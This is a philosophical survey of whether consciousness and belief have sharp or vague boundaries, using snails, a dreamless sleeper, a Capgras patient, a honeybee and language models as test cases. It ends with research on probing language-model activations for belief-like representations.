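If we ask what it would be like to be a borderline-conscious snail, we can imagine dim, blurry sensations or a complete blank, but we don't seem able to imagine anything in between. Schwitzgebel is drawn to the question too, but he thinks it asks for something impossible. If it is borderline whether there is anything it is like to be the snail, then there isn't determinately anything it is like, so any experience we manage to imagine will be the wrong one. He compares this to searching for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only the determinately bald. We wouldn't find any because the filter would exclude them.

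The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* adds an explanation based on a remark of Nagel's. To imagine an experience from the inside, we put ourselves into a conscious state that resembles it. So the closest we could come to imagining a borderline experience might be to produce a state that was itself only borderline conscious. We can also think about the snail from the outside, by describing a brain process that is halfway to being the kind that makes a creature conscious. If consciousness just is a process of that kind, then this is a way of conceiving of borderline consciousness, even if someone may feel that it isn't.

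These replies explain why we can't produce an example of borderline consciousness, but Michael Antony thinks we should be able to if "conscious" is vague. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), he notes that with most vague words we know roughly where the borderline cases are. Nobody who understands "child" can imagine that a 70-year-old is a borderline child. But we can imagine that only humans are conscious, that the boundary is somewhere near fish, or that plants are conscious too. Chin replies that Antony never explains why every vague word has to limit our imagination like this. If we expect science to correct our opinions about which creatures are conscious, it is unsurprising that we can imagine the boundary in many places.

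In 2008 Antony gave a more elaborate argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who understands a vague word can conceive of a series that leads from clear non-instances through borderline cases to clear instances.
2. To do this, she must think of everything in the series as having some feature that varies along it, as the men in a row from bald to not bald have different quantities of hair.
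3. Nothing in our ordinary idea of consciousness can be that feature.
4. Therefore, we can't conceive of borderline consciousness, and our concept of consciousness isn't vague.

The third premise needs the most defence. Having a point of view can't be the feature, because anything that has a point of view is already conscious. Faintness can't be the feature either, because a faint experience is still an experience. The number of active nerve cells could vary along the series, but Antony says this isn't part of our ordinary idea of consciousness, an idea that leaves open whether consciousness is physical.

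Chin answers that we can arrange creatures by their nervous systems without deciding that question. A dualist, who thinks that experience is something beyond the physical, can agree that people, snails and sponges have different numbers of nerve cells, and that we use such differences to judge which of them are conscious. Schwitzgebel accepts that we may not fully understand the word "conscious", but he doesn't think this gives it a sharp boundary. In 1500, people may have thought that gold shades gradually into lead, and that a thing is either alive or not. Both views are wrong, but "gold" and "alive" still referred to gold and to living things.

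Antony admits that our concept of consciousness might become vague one day, as the concept of life did, so his argument is only about the concept we have now. To conclude that there is a fact about whether the snail feels anything, we would also have to assume that our present concept is accurate, and the argument gives no reason to think so.

### Simon's argument from zombies

In philosophy, a *zombie* is a creature physically just like one of us but with no consciousness. Many philosophers think that we can conceive of zombies without contradiction. Simon uses this to argue that nothing could be a borderline case of consciousness:

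1. For every borderline case of any word, there is a description that can show a sufficiently competent speaker what makes it borderline.
2. No purely physical description, however complete, lets us rule out that everything in the world is determinately a zombie.
3. If a physical description could show that the snail is a borderline case of consciousness, it would let us rule this out, because a borderline case isn't determinately a zombie.
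4. So no physical description can show that the snail, or anything else, is a borderline case of consciousness.
5. No other description can show it either.
6. Therefore, nothing is a borderline case of consciousness.

Simon calls the first premise the *Positive Characterization Thesis*. If Al is five foot ten, his height shows why he is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. "Al is borderline tall" doesn't count, because it doesn't show why he is a borderline case.

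Simon's second premise is that even someone who knew every physical fact, and had completely mastered the word "conscious", couldn't deduce that anyone is conscious. He doesn't need to claim that zombies could really exist. This makes his argument harder for physicalists to dismiss, because many of them already accept that zombies are conceivable and deny only that they are possible.

Simon supports the fifth premise by going through the alternatives. If we say that the snail is either in pain or feeling nothing, and that it is borderline which, we need to describe a borderline case of pain. Tye once gave the example of a woman listening to fainter and fainter sounds through headphones, until she isn't sure whether she has heard anything. Simon replies that she could still have stopped hearing them at an exact point, without being able to tell where it was. He admits that he has no general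 proof that every description will fail, and that we may one day have the words to describe such a case. He makes an exception for *Russellian monism*, the view that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that matter's inner nature explains consciousness. If that is true, a description of this inner nature might explain what makes a snail a borderline case.

The argument seems to depend mostly on its first premise. If the second is true, no physical description can show that a creature is *clearly* conscious either. We recognise clear cases anyway, because each of us is one, but we can't recognise borderline cases in the same way, for the reason Schwitzgebel gives. So even if there were borderline cases of consciousness, we should expect to have no description that shows what makes them borderline, and the lack of one is weak evidence that they don't exist. Simon's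 thesis fits "tall", "rich" and "orange" well, but it may not hold for "conscious", which he himself says is extraordinary in having so few connections with physical descriptions.

### Can we always recognise a borderline case?

Antony and Simon both expect a competent speaker to be able to recognise borderline cases. Geoffrey Hall, in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022), challenges this with an argument from the logic of vagueness. It depends on two principles:

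- If a case is borderline, someone in a good enough position can know that it is.
- If it is borderline whether something is so, nobody can know that it is so, and nobody can know that it isn't.

Suppose it is borderline whether Jones is borderline bald. The second principle then implies that nobody can know that he is borderline bald. But the first principle implies that if he were borderline bald, somebody could know it. So he isn't borderline bald. The first principle also implies that somebody can know that it is borderline whether Jones is borderline bald. That person could repeat this reasoning and come to know that he isn't borderline bald, which the second principle rules out. So if both principles are true, it is never borderline whether someone is borderline bald.

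The two principles rule out higher-order vagueness, so there would be an exact number of hairs at which the borderline cases begin. People who can't believe this will probably reject the first principle, since the second is part of what most of us mean by "borderline". If they are right, there are borderline cases that nobody can recognise, so Antony and Simon can't assume that we would recognise borderline consciousness.

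This reply is less effective against Wright, who thinks higher-order vagueness is an illusion. It also doesn't explain why we can't recognise *any* borderline cases of consciousness, when Jones seems an obvious borderline case of baldness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hall explores ways in which the vagueness of consciousness might stop us from definitely knowing about its borderline cases. *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness* defends the general theory that something is borderline exactly when it is borderline whether it is borderline. On that theory, this lack of definite knowledge would be normal, and even Jones would not be a clear borderline case. Few people will want to say that about Jones, but Hall needs only the more modest claim that consciousness works this way.

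### The price of a sharp boundary

Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then the usual versions of several familiar theories of consciousness are false, including the identity theory, which holds that conscious states are brain states. Such theories would be false because they describe consciousness in vague terms. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked it to neural activity at *roughly* 40 cycles a second, and it is vague how close to 40 is close enough.

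Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, answer that physicalists can make their theories precise. They could say, for instance, that consciousness is neural activity at between 39.12409825 and 40.185282624 cycles a second, and define "neural" just as exactly. But then nobody could explain why activity just inside this range makes a creature conscious while activity just outside it doesn't. The seemingly enormous difference between having experiences and having none would also amount to a tiny physical difference.

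Epistemicists already accept cutoffs that nobody can explain. But Williamson thinks the cutoff for "bald" depends on how people use the word, and it is much harder to believe that whether a snail feels pain depends on how people use the word "conscious".

People who are confident of physicalism can therefore argue that consciousness isn't sharp, and people who are confident that it is sharp can argue against ordinary physicalism. According to Schwitzgebel, Philip Goff rejects borderline consciousness as inconceivable and instead accepts panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, which removes the need to look for the first conscious animal. Goff also thinks that when we attend to an experience in the right way, we grasp its essence, which would leave little room for borderline cases that we can't recognise. Schwitzgebel replies that we can know what something essentially is without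 knowing where its boundaries lie. For example, someone may know that gold is the element with 79 protons without knowing whether 79 protons held unusually far apart would count as gold.

Panpsychists also have to say which combinations of conscious particles are themselves conscious. For example, they have to say whether the snail and the leaf it is sitting on are conscious as a whole. If every combination is conscious, Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in a person's body belongs to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious things. If only some combinations are conscious, the boundary between them and the others must be either sharp or vague.

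Tye's solution is meant to avoid this. He used to think that consciousness was vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In his 2021 book he argues that it must be vague if it is physical, but that we can't conceive of borderline cases. He therefore distinguishes ordinary consciousness from what he calls *consciousness\**, a bare what-it's-likeness with no particular content, which every fundamental particle has. Human beings and some other animals have ordinary consciousness because the consciousness\* of their particles transfers to states that represent the world and are "poised" to guide thought and action. Tye compares this to a play that is elegant because each of its acts is, though elegant acts don't always make an elegant play. Rocks aren't conscious on his view, according to Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a summary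 that Tye has checked.

But it can be vague whether a snail has any states that are poised to guide action, as Tye accepts. If consciousness\* transfers only to poised states, it seems either vague whether it has transferred to the snail's states, or sharp for no apparent reason. Both reviews raise this objection, and Mendelovici and Bourget point out that Tye's main reply doesn't answer it. He says that a sharp property can play a vague role, which is true but doesn't explain how consciousness\* gets from the particles to the whole animal without becoming vague. So even if consciousness\* is sharp in electrons, it may still be vague whether the snail is conscious.

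### Could we just decide?

David Papineau thinks "conscious" may be indeterminate in a way that would let us settle the snail's case by choosing a more precise definition, much as we could with a borderline case of baldness. Suppose a language has a word for whale oil, and traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no answer to whether the old word applies to the new product, because nobody had needed to decide whether the word stood for a substance or for anything with that appearance and use. Similarly, "conscious" might refer to a kind of brain process that we have and snails lack, or to a role that several kinds of process can play. Schwitzgebel is less sure that this kind of indeterminacy exists, but thinks the snail could be a borderline case even without it.

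Chin argues that scientists who find several overlapping categories may choose which to call consciousness based on their research interests, as biologists do with "species". Chalmers objects that we can't "define the mouse's experience into or out of existence". Chin could reply that scientists would only be choosing which property a word picks out, which doesn't change the mouse. But many people will feel that this leaves out their question of whether the mouse feels anything. That feeling seems to come from the same intuition as the comparison with a light, so it adds little to the case for a sharp boundary.

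### The same arguments about belief

Suppose now that the snail has learned to connect a certain smell with food. It remembers this for a day and uses it to choose between two paths, but the memory affects nothing else it does. Someone who knew all this might still hesitate to say whether the snail believes there is food where the smell is. We can easily see why without imagining being the snail, because the question is about what its memory does.

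We also don't have the same intuition that belief must be all or nothing. Wittgenstein compared coming to believe things to a gradual dawn, and people readily say that a child half believes something. Antony's longer argument fails for belief because a series of creatures can vary in suitable features, such as how long they remember things and how many ways they use what they remember. These features are part of our ordinary idea of belief, and a creature can have them to some degree without being a believer. Using them also doesn't commit us to physicalism, since an immaterial soul could have a good or bad memory too.

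His shorter argument does apply to belief. Davidson put the boundary of belief near human beings and some interpretationists put it near thermometers, so we can imagine it in very different places. If this showed that a word is sharp, "has beliefs" would be sharp. But disagreement about what belief requires easily explains the range, and Chin's objection is as good here as it was for consciousness.

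Simon says that his argument doesn't extend to most other words. If the snail is a borderline believer, the description of its memory shows why, as his first premise requires. For belief, the second premise would have to be that every physical description leaves open the possibility that nothing has beliefs. That is doubtful. A zombie would hear the forecast, take an umbrella and tell its neighbour that it was going to rain. If we are willing to say that the zombie believes it will rain, a physical description can be enough to show that something has beliefs.

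Schwitzgebel's case against a sharp boundary, by contrast, applies to belief with little change. The abilities that matter come in degrees, and there is no sign that they always appear together. For belief, the equivalent of a single penny would be a creature with just one very simple belief, which most holists think is impossible. Hall's argument isn't specific to consciousness either, so if it is right, there may be borderline believers whom nobody can recognise as borderline.

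None of this proves that there are borderline believers. An epistemicist can accept the description of the snail's memory and still say that the snail falls on one side of a hidden line between having beliefs and lacking them, as she says about Jones's hair. But she would have only her general reasons for saying so, because the idea that there can be no in-between cases, which persuades many people about consciousness, has little appeal for belief. That idea about consciousness could still matter indirectly if only conscious things can have beliefs. People who hold that view will also deny that the zombie with the umbrella believes it is going to rain.

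## A person in dreamless sleep: does belief share the boundary of consciousness?

Ruth is in a dreamless sleep. She feels and thinks nothing, but she still seems to believe that grass is green. She learned this as a child, and she will say so at breakfast if anyone asks. A belief that someone has while not thinking of it is a *standing belief*, and at any moment nearly all of a person's beliefs are of this kind.

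Ruth is a good test for the following argument:

1. Only conscious things have beliefs.
2. Consciousness has a sharp boundary.
3. Therefore, belief has a sharp boundary.

Whether consciousness has a sharp boundary is disputed, as we saw with the snail, but suppose for now that it does. "Only conscious things have beliefs" can't mean that a believer must be conscious at the time, or Ruth would lose all her beliefs whenever she slept without dreaming. Perhaps it means that a believer must be capable of consciousness, or must be connected with it in some other way. Whether the argument works depends on what the connection is.

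### Where aboutness comes from

Ruth's belief is about grass. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, and many of them explain it by what causes a mental state or by what the state does. *Phenomenal intentionality theory* explains it by consciousness. When Ruth sees a red cube, for example, her experience presents a red cube to her, and on this theory that is enough to make it about one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions:

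| Version | Claim | What it implies about sleeping Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All aboutness consists in conscious experience | She is in no state that is about grass |
| Moderate | All aboutness consists in conscious experience or at least partly derives from it | She can believe that grass is green if her belief derives from conscious states |
| Weak | Some aboutness consists in conscious experience | Nothing, since her belief may owe nothing to consciousness |

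A defender of the strong version could say that Ruth's belief is itself an experience, but nobody seems to have said this about standing beliefs. Most defenders of the theory accept only the moderate version.

One argument for the theory involves a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth. The Martian couldn't tell from these facts whether Ruth is thinking about rabbits or about undetached parts of rabbits, yet she is definitely thinking about rabbits. Defenders conclude that what it is like to have the thought must determine what it is about. But this requires thoughts about rabbits to feel different from thoughts about rabbit parts, and many philosophers deny that thoughts have distinctive feelings of this kind. It also requires that the physical facts not determine what Ruth is thinking, which physicalists have good reason to reject.

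The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the "all" in these claims covers only actual mental states. Even the strong version therefore allows for possible creatures whose beliefs have nothing to do with consciousness. Since *possible* borderline cases are enough for vagueness, anyone who wants to show that "has beliefs" is precise needs the stronger claim that such creatures are impossible.

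### Conscious but not yet a believer

Even if nothing could have beliefs without being able to be conscious, and this ability were perfectly sharp, it wouldn't follow that belief is sharp. Similarly, nobody can be a veteran member of parliament without winning an election, and an official declares the winner at a definite moment, but a member doesn't become a veteran at any definite moment.

We can see what a sharp requirement does by adding one to the line of ancestors. Suppose that believing requires consciousness and also enough memory and flexibility, and that the acceptable cutoffs for "enough" run from number 401 to number 600, as before. Which ancestors are borderline believers then depends on when consciousness began:

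| First conscious ancestor | Borderline believers |
|---|---|
| Number 300 | 401 to 599 |
| Number 500 | 500 to 599 |
| Number 650 | None |

If consciousness began at number 300, the borderline cases stay the same. If it began at number 500, her mother clearly had no beliefs, and number 500 was a borderline case. There is a sharp first believer only if consciousness began at number 600 or later. If it began at number 650, numbers 600 to 649 did everything else that believers do without being conscious. Even then, "has beliefs" would be vague as long as there could be a conscious creature with the memory and flexibility of number 500.

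Some creatures are probably conscious but have no beliefs. If Ella feels hungry at a week old, she is conscious, but few people would say that she has beliefs yet. Her borderline period for belief then comes after she has become conscious, so even if her consciousness had a sharp start, that wouldn't give her a sharp first belief.

### Could she still wake up?

Defenders of the moderate version have to explain how Ruth's belief derives from conscious states. The simplest explanation is that she is disposed to have those states. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (2011, first published in 1990), Searle says that all unconscious intentionality must be accessible in principle to consciousness. On this account, Ruth believes that grass is green because something in her brain can produce the conscious thought that it is.

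But a disposition can be stronger or weaker. If we woke Ruth on a hundred nights and asked her what colour grass is, the right thought would come to her every time. A half-forgotten surname, like the college neighbour's, might come to her on fifty. Even if it were never vague whether she had the thought, it would be unclear whether fifty was enough for belief. It is also unclear how much work someone can need to reach a thought and still count as already believing it. Ruth would agree at once that lawns aren't purple, though she may never have considered it. She would also agree that 17 times 23 is 391, but only after a minute's arithmetic.

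These examples make only particular beliefs borderline. To make Ruth a borderline *believer*, suppose that she falls ill and sinks over a week from sleep into a coma, without dreaming or waking. On Monday a loud noise would wake her. On Wednesday it would take a drug, on Friday an operation that no surgeon has yet performed, and by Sunday nothing could wake her. All her standing beliefs depend on her being able to wake, so they become borderline together. She is clearly unconscious all week, but by Friday it is unclear whether she still has any beliefs. Adding that she need only be able to wake "in principle" doesn't settle this, because it is unclear whether that covers Friday's operation.

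Searle's critics also doubt that being disposed to have the right thoughts is enough for belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke objects that a man may think only non-sexist thoughts and still behave in plainly sexist ways, much as Juliet's conduct doesn't fit her opinions about race. If behaviour counts too, it can be vague how much of the right behaviour someone needs to have the belief.

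### Connections and interpreters

Brian Loar, Terry Horgan and John Tienson appeal instead to how a standing belief functions alongside conscious states. Ruth's belief is about grass because it is connected with many experiences, such as seeing lawns and picturing meadows. Horgan and George Graham later suggested that conscious states serve as "anchor points" for interpreting the rest of the mind. According to Pitt's *The Quality of Thought* (2024), they propose that an unconscious state has whatever content the one correct interpretation of the whole network gives it, and they admit that requiring a single correct interpretation is a problem.

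It is also unclear how many connections are enough, as it was with Mrs T's memories. Suppose an animal definitely has conscious experiences of smell, but its only state that might be a belief is a stored memory that affects just a few of them. The animal may be a borderline believer even though it is clearly conscious.

Uriah Kriegel's account relies on an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about experience and the physical world. Ruth's state is about grass if this interpreter would be disposed to say so, whether or not one exists. But knowing everything about number 500's brain and behaviour didn't settle whether she had beliefs, so even an ideal interpreter might hesitate. Saying that a creature has no beliefs whenever the interpreter hesitates would give belief a sharp boundary only if the line between hesitating and not hesitating were sharp, and there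 is no reason to expect that.

Pitt objects that an unconscious state could have many possible interpretations, with no fact about which is correct. As with the rival interpretations of number 620, this lack of a correct interpretation makes a creature a borderline believer only if one of the interpretations gives it no beliefs. Kriegel's account also gives little support to the claim that only conscious things have beliefs. It relies on the interpreter's conscious states, so, taken literally, it seems to allow a zombie to have standing beliefs.

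### Denying that the sleeper believes anything

Galen Strawson, Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt deny that standing beliefs are about anything. In *Conscious Belief* (2016), Pitt argues that to believe something is to think it consciously while endorsing it. He is responding to Tim Crane, who thinks beliefs are never conscious, because they must persist through periods of unconsciousness to guide what we do. Pitt replies that a belief can last only a moment, as when someone accepts something and immediately changes her mind.

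Pitt also uses the example of a dreamless sleeper. We can truly say that she sings well or has a Liverpool accent even while she is silent, and he thinks "she believes that grass is green" is true of her only in this way. In his view, she has a disposition to believe it but not the belief itself, just as a computer that is switched off contains instructions for producing photographs but no photographs.

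His view suggests a better version of the argument:

1. To have a belief is to be in a conscious state of a certain kind.
2. It is never vague whether something is in a conscious state of that kind.
3. Therefore, it is never vague whether something has a belief.

If the premises are true, this gives belief a sharp boundary. But the second premise requires endorsement, as well as consciousness, to have a sharp boundary. Simon thinks consciousness is sharp, yet allows that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. Similarly, a drowsy woman who hears a noise may be conscious of the thought that someone is downstairs, while it is unclear whether she endorses it or is only entertaining it. Pitt's view that thinking is a distinctive kind of experience may help to separate thoughts from mental pictures, but he says it concerns the content of thoughts and implies nothing about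 what it is like to endorse them.

The view also has counterintuitive consequences. Ruth stops being a believer whenever her dreams stop, and someone completely absorbed in a piece of music may not be a believer either. Pitt admits that the contrary intuition is "quite strong" and that we need a very good reason to reject it. His reason is that the content of a thought consists in experience, so a state that isn't an experience can't have that content. He therefore rejects any account on which Ruth's belief derives its aboutness from something else. In his book he says that being interpretable as thinking something doesn't amount to thinking it, just as being interpretable as in pain doesn't amount to being in pain.

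The comparisons with singing and photographs aren't entirely convincing. We distinguish a woman who sings from one who is singing, but we rarely say that someone "is believing" something. And a woman who wipes her hard drive will say she has lost her holiday photographs.

The sharp boundary also doesn't settle the question most people were asking, because Pitt still thinks Ruth is *disposed* to believe that grass is green, and during her illness it becomes vague whether she has this disposition. He has made "believes" precise by using it for something much rarer, but what we ordinarily call having beliefs, and he calls being disposed to believe, remains vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the disagreement over standing states may be partly about words, since most of the philosophers involved agree that Ruth has some such disposition.

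### From vague representation to a looser connection

We can also argue in the other direction. If belief is vague and consciousness isn't, they can't be as closely connected as the argument requires. Perkins and Bayne argue this way about perception in *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness*. They target *representationalism*, the view that for each kind of experience there is some property such that a person has the experience if and only if she perceives things as having that property.

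In their example, Avril looks at a dark red canvas and sees it accurately. In a series of further situations, the canvas is slightly more orange each time, until it is bright orange, while her experience stays exactly the same. At the end she no longer sees it accurately, and somewhere in the middle it is vague whether she does.

Perkins and Bayne assume a form of supervaluationism on which every property is precise. "Small number" is vague because it might express being less than 19, or being less than 20, and nothing settles which. If it is vague whether Avril sees the canvas accurately, it must similarly be vague which precise range of colours she perceives it as having. But it isn't vague which experience she has, because having an experience is also a property. Let E mean that she has her experience, R that she perceives the canvas as having a particular colour property, and D "determinately".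 Then:

1. D(E ↔ R), if representationalism is determinately true.
2. DE, because it is never vague whether someone has a property.
3. Therefore, DR.
4. But there is no colour property that she determinately perceives the canvas as having, so DR is false.

The third line follows because whatever determinately follows from something determinate is itself determinate. Representationalists can reply that some properties are vague, or that their theory is true but not determinately true, though Perkins and Bayne think that second reply would make the theory deeply mysterious. They can also keep half of the connection, because the argument doesn't rule out that anyone who perceives things as having a certain property has a certain experience.

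This doesn't support a sharp boundary of the kind philosophers disagree about in the snail's case. On the same assumptions, every property that "bald" might express is also precise, yet "bald" is vague. And in Avril's case, it is vague *which* colour property she perceives the canvas as having, but not whether she perceives it as having any.

For a similar argument about believers, we need creatures for which it is vague whether they have any beliefs. Ella at ten months and the snail with a day-long memory seem to be examples. If it is never vague which conscious states they are in, then having a belief can't determinately be the same as being in one of those states. Pitt could deny that Ella and the snail are borderline cases, but our reasons for thinking they are, based on what they can do, seem at least as strong as the case for identifying belief with a kind of experience.

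### Replacing the neurons one at a time

If consciousness is vague, its connection with belief could make belief vague too. A thought experiment by David Chalmers helps to show how. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game while silicon chips replace his neurons one by one, doing exactly the same jobs. The series ends with Robot, who has no neurons left but behaves just like Dave. If Robot isn't conscious, because silicon is the wrong material, then Dave's vivid experience either disappears suddenly when a single neuron is replaced or fades. If it fades, Joe, halfway along the series, sees pale pink and murky brown uniforms but insists that they are bright red and yellow. Chalmers finds both possibilities extremely implausible and concludes that Robot would be conscious.

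Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes another possibility, in which it is indeterminate whether Joe has exactly the same vivid experience as Dave, but determinate that he has no other experience, such as a dim one. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is certainly no bronze of anyone else. If vague sentences can be neither true nor false, it is not true of any particular neuron that Dave's experience was there before its replacement and gone afterwards.

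This depends on a kind of holism, according to which the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Without holism, if all the neurons that encode visual information were replaced first, Joe would seem to lose conscious sight but still describe the game. Mogensen admits that holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts it. He also has a reply for epistemicists, who think that the experience disappears at one particular neuron. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in ever fainter pencil, the writing fades, but it describes the socks as equally bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the brain activity that supports an experience could degrade while what the experience represents stays just as vivid until the experience disappears. Mogensen's replies show how to resist Chalmers's argument, but they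 don't show that Robot isn't conscious.

If belief depends only on what a system does, Dave, Joe and Robot all believe that there is a game on, because they remember, reason and act in the same way. They therefore don't form a series from believer to non-believer. A parallel argument about belief requires a reason for thinking that Robot has no beliefs, such as the claim that belief depends on consciousness. It also requires that Dave can't lose some of his beliefs and keep others. Otherwise, replacing the neurons that store what he knows about basketball might remove only those beliefs, even though he would still talk about the game as knowledgeably as before. Mrs T did lose beliefs one at a time, but only because she lost information, and Joe's chips still store all of Dave's information.

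On these assumptions, Joe is an unusual borderline believer, because none of his beliefs is half formed. Either he believes everything that Dave believes or he believes nothing, and it is indeterminate which. He clearly meets every requirement for belief except perhaps consciousness, so if it is vague whether he is conscious, it is vague whether he has beliefs. But a sharp boundary for consciousness would not guarantee a sharp boundary for belief, because a creature can be clearly conscious and have only some of the other abilities that belief requires.

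## A honeybee, a deluded patient and a language model: one scale or many?

A honeybee that finds clover flies home and comes back for more. If someone carries it across the meadow in a box, it can often still find its hive. It learns quickly and acts on what it has learned, but it learns about only a few things, such as flowers, landmarks and the way home.

Victor has *Capgras delusion*, a condition in which people insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. He says this about his wife and seems to mean it. But he hasn't called the police or gone looking for his real wife, and he has breakfast with the supposed impostor every morning.

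A language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, can answer questions about tax law, mosses and the kings of Sweden. But if a user tells it that her dog's name is Biscuit, no trace of this will remain when she starts a new conversation, unless the system has a separate memory.

All three fall short of the usual pattern of belief, but in different ways. Victor is clearly a believer, because he believes that he is married and that breakfast is at eight. Only his belief about the impostor is in doubt. It is unclear whether the bee and the model have any beliefs at all. If being a believer were like being tall, there would be an answer to which of them is closer to being one.

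### Between believing and imagining

Most researchers agree on two features of belief, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Delusion*. People form and revise their beliefs in response to evidence, and those beliefs combine with the right desires to make them act in many different situations. Victor's delusion fits neither feature well. Gregory Currie and others have therefore suggested that people like Victor only imagine what they say they believe.

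Imagining and believing usually work differently. The main example in Sinhababu's *Imagination and Belief* is someone who imagines that he is Spider-Man. He can do this while believing that he isn't, and he doesn't try to shoot webs. He can also start imagining it at will, but he can't simply decide to believe that someone in front of him is juggling pineapples.

Victor's state is like imagining in that it is largely cut off from the rest of what he thinks. He has no account of who replaced his wife, or why. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites an observation by Davies and colleagues that Capgras patients don't seem to work the consequences of the delusion into their general view of the world. But Victor didn't choose to think that his wife is an impostor, and he can't stop when he likes. *Imagination and delusion* points out another problem for the imagination view,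 that what people imagine tends to turn into belief. Someone who thinks that Victor is only imagining must explain why his imagining hasn't become a belief.

The philosopher Andy Egan proposes that delusions like Victor's are something between belief and imagination, which he calls "bimagination". Schwitzgebel also thinks delusions are in between, because they fit only part of the dispositional pattern of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that delusions often explain what people do. If Victor locked his bedroom door at night, for example, his delusion would be the obvious explanation. That would make the delusion more like a belief, but it wouldn't explain why he still doesn't look for his wife.

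"In between" can mean two things here, as it could with infants. If bimagination is a third kind of state, Victor clearly doesn't believe that his wife is an impostor. If his state merely has some features of belief and lacks others, he may be a borderline case of believing it.

It also matters whether there is one way of being in between or many. Susanna Schellenberg argues in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* that imaginings and beliefs lie on a continuum, which she thinks explains how people can become absorbed in make-believe. Suppose a girl pretending to be a bear is so absorbed that she growls at the postman and refuses to use a spoon. She and Victor might both be near the middle of a single line between imagining and believing. But she acts on her idea and could drop it as soon as someone offered her an ice cream, while Victor hardly acts on his and can't drop it. Egan's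 view that an attitude can be more or less like belief along very many dimensions describes this difference better.

### Profiles instead of a ranking

Researchers who study animal consciousness have faced a similar choice. Doctors often place unconscious patients on a scale that runs from coma to full wakefulness, and it is tempting to put crows, octopuses and bees on such a scale too. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that this would be a mistake. They propose a profile for each species, with five dimensions:

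- how richly the animal perceives things;
- how finely it experiences things as good or bad;
- how unified its experience is at any one time;
- how well its experience hangs together over time;
- how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

Even the first of these doesn't give a single ranking. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than we do, but less detailed experiences of sight. Within sight, an animal may take in a lot at once but distinguish few shades, or the reverse. Birch and colleagues say that one species has richer visual experience overall if it does better on every component. They think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus.

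Shevlin recommends something similar for belief. He points out that even ordinary human beliefs vary widely. A man's religious convictions may last all his life, shape his friendships and cause him pain when he doubts them, but his belief about where he left his glasses does none of this and may be gone in an hour. Shevlin suggests describing states by how far they have each feature, rather than asking which features are essential to belief. These features include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries.

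We could then say that a language model has states somewhat like beliefs without saying that they are like ours in every way. Shevlin notes that much of what a model picks up from a user lasts only for one conversation, or belongs to one user's account. But a model's states cover almost every subject that people write about, while a chess computer's "beliefs" are all about chess, and the model can combine its states to reach new conclusions. Shevlin only sketches how such a system would work, and doesn't say how to weigh one feature against another.

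A *capacity profile* is a list of separate scores for the abilities that make up believing. It could describe a single state, such as Victor's delusion, or a whole creature. Victor's delusion might score low even if Victor himself scores high overall, just as a good tennis player can have a weak backhand.

### Looking inside the model

To give a language model scores, we need to know what to measure. We can't use the ticket that measured Nora's confidence in rain, because a language model can't collect the winnings and it is unclear whether it would care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore suggest looking inside the model. Researchers can read every number a model computes and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain.

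As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a separate, usually much smaller program that receives some of these numbers, without the sentence, and tries to work out whether the model treats the sentence as true. It is a little like telling from a brain scan whether somebody believes what she is reading. Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for calling what a probe finds a belief-like representation:

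- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it is roughly consistent, and it stays the same when we rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

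A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties can coincide with truth. A probe trained on well-known facts may have learned to detect what most people in the West believe, or what is easy to check online. In one set of experiments, probes reached over 80 per cent accuracy on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes were not detecting truth.

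We can test whether a model's judgments are coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a model treats "it is even" as very likely, it should treat "it is odd" as very unlikely. Passing this test isn't enough to show that the model has beliefs of its own, since it could be representing what most people in the West believe, which may be fairly coherent too.

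To test whether a language model uses the activations that seem to represent truth, researchers alter them. For example, they ask the model whether Paris is in France, change the activations that seem to stand for "true" into those that seem to stand for "false", and check whether the answer gets worse. If it reliably does, the model was probably using those activations. It is harder to predict what else should change, because a model would need accurate beliefs to deceive someone as much as to inform them.

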